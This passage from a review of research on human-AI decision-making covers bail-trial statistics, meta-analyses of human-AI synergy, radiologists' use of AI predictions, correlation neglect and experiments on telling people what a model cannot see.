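and prove that the best rule shows advice where V is positive and highest, until the budget runs out. Suppose advice reduces people's errors from 30 to 20 percent on one kind of case but increases them from 20 to 25 percent on another. With equal numbers of each, always showing it reduces the average error rate from 25 to 22.5 percent, while showing it only for the first kind reduces it to 20.

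V must be estimated from data, and Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on the harm from estimation errors. In their method, different people judge the same case with and without advice, and the method needs the correct answer for every case. It therefore suits tasks such as spotting fraudulent emails better than bail decisions, where a randomized trial reveals only differences in error.

In two user studies, a learned rule for when to show AI advice did at least as well as letting participants choose when to see it. The rule's advantage varied between the tasks, perhaps because people followed advice less when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it. A rule learned from a trial in which advice appears automatically may therefore perform differently in a workplace where staff request it.

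### Judging a decision by both outcomes

All these error rates depend only on what would happen if the defendant went free, not on whether bail would have changed the outcome. *Triage Score* sorts defendants into four groups according to their potential outcomes with and without bail.

| Group | New arrest if released | New arrest with cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
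| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |
| Backlash | No | Yes |

If decisions are judged only by how people would behave if released without cash bail, cash bail counts as correct for both the preventable and the hopeless groups, although it prevents a new arrest only in the preventable group. In the backlash group, cash bail causes a new arrest, perhaps because paying it leaves the person short of money.

Nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to, because only one of the two outcomes ever happens. In their 2020 paper on Dane County, Imai and colleagues assume that the backlash group is empty. Advice can then change the overall rate of new arrests only through the preventable group. The trial reveals whether advice made bail more or less common in that group, but the size of the change equals

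(new-arrest rate without advice − new-arrest rate with advice) / share of preventable cases

If 5 percent of cases are preventable, the final one-point difference in new arrests would mean that advice made bail 20 points less common among the people bail deters. Since the one-point difference may be due to chance, the trial provides almost no evidence about how advice affected them.

To estimate such effects exactly, the 2020 paper also assumes that the judge had no relevant private information, and then tests how much the results depend on that assumption. Any such information would be a hidden confounder that could bias these estimates, even though the advice was randomized.

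Stensrud, Didelez and Sarvet (2023), in *Discussion of ‘Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making’*, object that no one can ever obtain empirical evidence for the notions and assumptions behind these quantities. In their reply, Imai and colleagues argue that a judge's aim can't be stated without both outcomes. If advice led to harsher decisions and less crime, a comparison of averages would not show how many people had received bail needlessly. That is a good reason to look beyond crime rates, but doing so doesn't require both outcomes for the same person. The 2025 method measures changes in needless bail, as it defines the term, from the outcome under release alone.

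*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) establishes which judgements about a patient's outcomes both with and without treatment can be supported by data. For example, in one hypothetical group of 100 patients, a drug has no effect, and 50 survive with or without it. In another group of 100, the drug saves 50 patients and kills the other 50. Even a perfect trial would find 50 percent survival with and without the drug in both groups, so no trial could tell the two cases apart. The difference would matter to someone who thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one.

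Koch and Imai prove that, even without hidden confounding, policies can be compared exactly only if the loss is additive. An additive loss is a sum of separate terms for each potential outcome, with no term for a particular combination of outcomes. It can include regret, such as a penalty for detaining someone who would have behaved well if released.

With only two options, however, regret adds nothing to the ranking of policies. Let a be the loss from the outcome of the chosen option and b the loss from the outcome of the rejected one. Leaving out the cost of the decision itself, the total loss is

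a(chosen) + b(rejected) = [a(chosen) − b(chosen)] + [b(chosen) + b(rejected)]

The last bracket includes both outcomes whatever the decision, so it is the same for every policy. An ordinary loss equal to the first bracket therefore ranks policies in the same order as the additive loss. With three options, such as release, supervision and detention, an additive loss can produce rankings that no ordinary loss can.

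*Triage Score* applies this theory to the Utah trial. It compares judges with and without the score under many combinations of costs and regrets, and finds that the preferred system can depend on the combination. But its main analysis reduces the judges' options to release or cash bail, so ordinary costs could reproduce each of its rankings. The theory would matter more if the analysis distinguished the four options Utah judges had: release, low bail, high bail and detention without bail.

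The Utah study can estimate results for all three systems, including the score alone, because Imai and colleagues assume that they have all the information the judges had. The assumption is unusually plausible because the judges held no hearing and the researchers obtained the files. But the analysis uses a language model's internal representation of the police officers' written accounts, and any relevant detail that this representation misses is a hidden confounder even though it is in the file. The estimate for the score alone depends on the assumption of complete information, but when there are only two options, judges with and without the score can be compared without it.

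## Experiments that control what the human knows

In a laboratory, researchers can test people, the AI, and people using the AI on the same cases. They choose cases whose correct answers they already know, such as photographs of identified birds, and score every decision against those answers. A participant's choice doesn't hide or change the correct answer, whereas detaining a defendant hides whether he would have returned to court. If researchers also choose at random who sees the AI's output, hidden confounding can't bias the comparison.

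A drawback of these experiments is that participants usually have no private information. A doctor who reads a case on a screen can't notice how frail the patient looks, whereas in a field trial of AI advice she still sees the patient. Researchers can give participants facts that they withhold from the model, but a number in a table is easier to use than an impression. A laboratory study that finds no complementarity may have removed the information that would produce it in a hospital.

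### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. They call complementarity "synergy" and measure it by comparing people who have the AI's help with the better of people alone and the AI alone. According to MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, people with AI did better on average than people alone, but significantly worse than that better performer.

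Where people outperformed the AI, the human-AI combination tended to beat both, but where the AI was stronger, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. MIT Sloan gives an example of each.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was right 73 percent of the time in both tasks, so people had the same room to improve on it. People working with the AI scored 17 percentage points higher than the AI alone on the birds and four points lower on the reviews. Malone's explanation is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

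The results also depended on the type of task. Most of the experiments involved decisions, which is mostly what hospitals, courts and banks need help with. In these experiments, the human-AI combination tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. The average effect was positive in tasks that involved creating content, but only about 10 percent of the papers studied such tasks.

These breakdowns don't show how many tasks gave people information that the AI lacked. In both examples, the AI could also examine the review or the photograph, so the people who classified birds probably did better because of skill. Private information could have a similar effect, because it makes people more likely to outperform the AI. But an average over experiments that mostly lack it is a poor guide to cases where people have it, such as when a doctor can examine her patient.

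### When both sides have the same information

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a comparison of this kind, published in *Science*. Generalist physicians and an AI system, MAI-DxO, worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80 percent of the time and the physicians 47 percent.

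Because the cases have known diagnoses, hidden confounding can't explain these gaps. The AI may have asked better questions, interpreted the answers better, or both. But a simulated case contains only what somebody wrote into it. If the case file notes that a patient looks frail, the AI is given an observation that a doctor at the bedside would have had to make, and if the file omits it, neither the AI nor the doctor can use it.

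The figures also compare physicians alone with the AI alone, so they don't measure what the two could achieve together. To beat the AI on the typical cases, physicians would need to gain more than 33 percentage points from seeing patients in person. A team could beat the AI with a much smaller gain, by correcting some of the 20 percent of cases that the AI got wrong without introducing errors in the others.

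Correcting an AI's errors is hard when people have no information the AI lacks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same questions on subjects that included science, long documents and detecting deception. The model alone answered 68.9 percent correctly. Choosing between the human and AI answers with a rule based on how confident each was raised this to 69.3 percent. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 percent of questions, so a perfect rule could have reached about 78 percent, but the model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

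Xu and colleagues also tested advice by showing people the model's two most likely answers. On the 122 questions about which the model was least confident, people were right 28.4 percent of the time alone and 38.3 percent with the advice, while the model alone was right 37.7 percent of the time. The 0.6-point difference between advised people and the model could easily be due to chance. People improved mainly by adopting the model's correct answers, and did not get significantly better where the model was wrong.

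### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

An experiment can measure the value of additional information by randomizing who receives it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 227 professional radiologists who diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's estimated probability of each condition, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. This design separated the effect of the AI's estimates from the effect of the history. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which the AI lacked because it used only the X-ray.

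The history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' stated probabilities and the correct answers by 4 percent. The AI's predictions did not significantly reduce this average gap, although the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. The history was not noticeably more or less useful when the radiologists also had the AI's predictions.

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 percent. They did better when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, but worse when its prediction was uncertain. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the experiment found no complementarity on average.

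The AI scored 0.85 on the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Statistically combining its predictions with the judgments of radiologists who had seen the history but not the AI's output raised the score to 0.88. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but they didn't achieve this gain themselves. Similarly, an expert can pass the swapping test for private information and still make poor use of an AI's advice.

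The definition of a correct answer affects how much these results can show. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists to read each X-ray together with the history, and counted a condition as present if the probabilities they gave it averaged above 50 percent. This gives an answer for every patient, whatever the participants decide. But the radiologists had seen the history, so participants who also saw it might agree with them more often, even when it misled them all. The scoring also could not credit a treating doctor for noticing something that appears in neither the X-ray nor the history.

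### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues explain the missing gain with a model of how radiologists revise their estimates. It uses odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = b · (evidence from the AI) + d · log(odds before)

For an ideal radiologist, b and d both equal 1, and the AI's evidence includes only what her own reading doesn't already reflect. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. When a prediction should have quadrupled the odds, the radiologists typically raised them by a factor of only about 1.4.

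*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds that people underweight AI advice, in an experiment where the AI gave a recommendation instead of a probability. But underweighting can't explain why the AI made some readings worse, because a radiologist who moves her estimate too little in the right direction still gets closer to the ideal estimate.

In the best-fitting model, radiologists also make the mistake of treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, which economists call correlation neglect. Suppose 20 percent of patients have a condition, and a shadow on the X-ray quadruples the odds. A radiologist who sees the shadow raises her estimate from 20 to 50 percent. The AI detects the same shadow and also reports 50 percent. She gains no new information from the report, so she should stay at 50 percent. If she treats it as separate evidence, she quadruples the odds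 again and arrives at 80 percent.

The mistake can also move an estimate in the wrong direction. When the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although an ideal combination of the two readings would have lowered them. In the cases where the theory predicted that this mistake would do harm, seeing the AI's prediction increased the average gap from the correct answer by 0.042, whereas ideal use of it would have reduced the gap by 0.085. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this model, but it fits the data significantly better than versions in which radiologists allow for the overlap.

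They also calculate who should read each X-ray. Given how radiologists use the AI, most cases should go either to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction or to the AI alone. This is a form of deferral, and it avoids having to combine the two readings.

### How much overlap a team can tolerate

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when correlation neglect eliminates the gain from advice. In their model, a human and an AI estimate an unknown quantity from a set of equally informative clues, and each sees some of the clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human also has. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, and τ_H and τ_A the precision that the human's and the AI's clues add. The expected squared errors are

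human alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)

human with AI: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The last formula applies to a human who knows how accurate the AI is but treats all its clues as new. If all three precisions equal 1, the human and the AI each have an error of 0.5 when working alone. Their joint results are below.

| Overlap | Error if the human allows for the overlap | Error if she ignores it |
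|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 25% | 0.385 | 0.389 |
| 50% | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| 75% | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.487 | 0.533 |

The human and the AI have the same number of clues here, so at 75 percent overlap a quarter of the human's clues are private. She could use them to reduce the error to 0.467, but correlation neglect cancels the whole gain. At 90 percent overlap she still has some private clues, but the AI's advice makes her less accurate than she would be alone.

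Amin and colleagues prove that when λ is below one half, advice always improves on the human alone, even if she ignores the overlap. When λ is above one half, advice from a weak AI harms her, and it helps only if τ_A exceeds (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H). To beat the AI as well, the overlap must satisfy

λ < 1/2 + τ_H / 2(τ₀ + τ_H)

which is 0.75 in the example. Above that limit, the team can't beat both parties at any level of AI strength. Below it, the team can still lose to a strong AI. At 50 percent overlap, the AI does better alone once its precision is more than about 1.4 times the human's. A human who allowed for the overlap would always add something, as long as she had at least one clue that the AI lacked.

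The model also shows that telling people to trust an AI more could backfire, because underweighting the AI partly protects them from counting the same evidence twice. At 90 percent overlap, a human who gives the AI's evidence only 26 percent of its proper weight, as the radiologists did, has an error of about 0.496, slightly lower than when she works alone. If training persuaded her to give it full weight but not to allow for the overlap, her error would rise to 0.533.

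### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Amin and colleagues assume that the human knows how accurate the AI is. Byun and Wilder consider someone who knows only that the AI's predictions have at least some relationship with the truth, and who wants to be certain of doing better than she would alone. Negatively correlated errors make this possible. If the errors may be positively correlated, she can be certain of a gain only if

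γ < δ · (share of the variation in her own forecasts that is noise)

where γ is the highest plausible covariance between her errors and the AI's, and δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth. If δ is 0.4 and a quarter of the variation in her forecasts is noise, γ must be below 0.1. The better her own forecasts are, the less shared error she can tolerate. This is a condition for improving on the human alone, so complementarity requires more.

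Byun and Wilder tested whether real errors meet the condition by comparing people's forecasts with those of the language models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 for questions about future events and 0.22 for the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Part of the 0.96 correlation may reflect chance in the events themselves. If two forecasters each give an event a 60 percent chance and it happens, both are wrong by 40 points, even if they relied on completely different information.

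Asking the model to reason as a contrarian reduced the correlation to 0.50 for future events and to −0.34 for the survey experiments. For the survey experiments, a cautious combination of the two forecasts had a squared error of 0.0049, compared with 0.0052 for the best use of the human forecasts alone. No other prompt that Byun and Wilder tried made the correlation negative. They suggest training models to provide information that complements human judgment, and Amin and colleagues propose training them to predict what people miss.

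### Telling people what the model cannot see

If people count the same evidence twice because they don't know what the AI has used, telling them might help. Kenneth Holstein, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this idea in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*. They asked 664 people to predict house prices from eight features, with the help of a model that used only five. The model lacked the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the house's materials and finish. Adding those three features would have raised its accuracy from 70 percent to about 81 percent, so the participants' additional information was valuable.

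The houses were chosen so that the missing features would raise the model's prediction for half of them and lower it for the other half, so nobody could succeed just by always guessing higher than the model. Participants practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each guess, and then predicted 12 more without feedback. One group received no information about what the model lacked. A second group read a notice at the start that listed the three missing features, and a third group read the notice and also saw a reminder with every house.

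Among participants with more experience of browsing for homes, the reminders led to predictions that more closely followed a combination of the model's output and the missing features. Without reminders, some experienced participants largely dismissed the model. The reminders led less experienced participants to give more weight to the rating of materials and finish.

Neither the initial notice nor the repeated reminders significantly changed accuracy overall. On average, participants' predictions were closer to the true price than the model's by about $17,500 with no notice, $15,600 with the initial notice and $20,200 with repeated reminders. The initial notice made less experienced people less accurate. Holstein and colleagues suggest that it may have lowered their trust in the model without showing them how to correct it.

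The effect may have been small partly because participants didn't need the prompts. All three groups learned to use the bathrooms and the rating, probably because they had only eight features to consider and saw the true prices during practice. A doctor with hundreds of facts and no quick feedback might benefit more from prompts. The experiment shows that people with private information could improve on the AI, but it had no group that worked without the model, so it doesn't show whether the AI helped them.

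Such prompts could make people more likely to count the same evidence twice. The type of heating, for example, predicts price well by itself, but adding it to the model would have raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the other features already carried most of the same information. A person who learns that the model doesn't use the type of heating might therefore adjust for it too much. Participants did not make this mistake, perhaps because 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same heating and feedback showed them that it mattered little. In a hospital, nobody can check whether an impression repeats information already in the model's inputs if the impression was never recorded.

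### Learning from feedback

Feedback may also affect the average result across laboratory studies. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. The typical study had one session, 30 cases and no practice, and only 10 of the 74 told participants whether they had been right.

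| Condition | Synergy, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A positive estimate means that people with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. The clearest result is that explanations without feedback were associated with worse performance. Neither positive estimate is clearly different from zero. None of the studies randomized feedback, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary it directly.

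If feedback does teach people when to trust an AI, experts making real decisions may find this harder to learn than laboratory participants do. The selective labels that prevent an analyst from scoring the experts' decisions also prevent the experts from checking their own judgment against the AI's. Experts may have important information that the model lacks and still have no good way to learn how much weight to give it.
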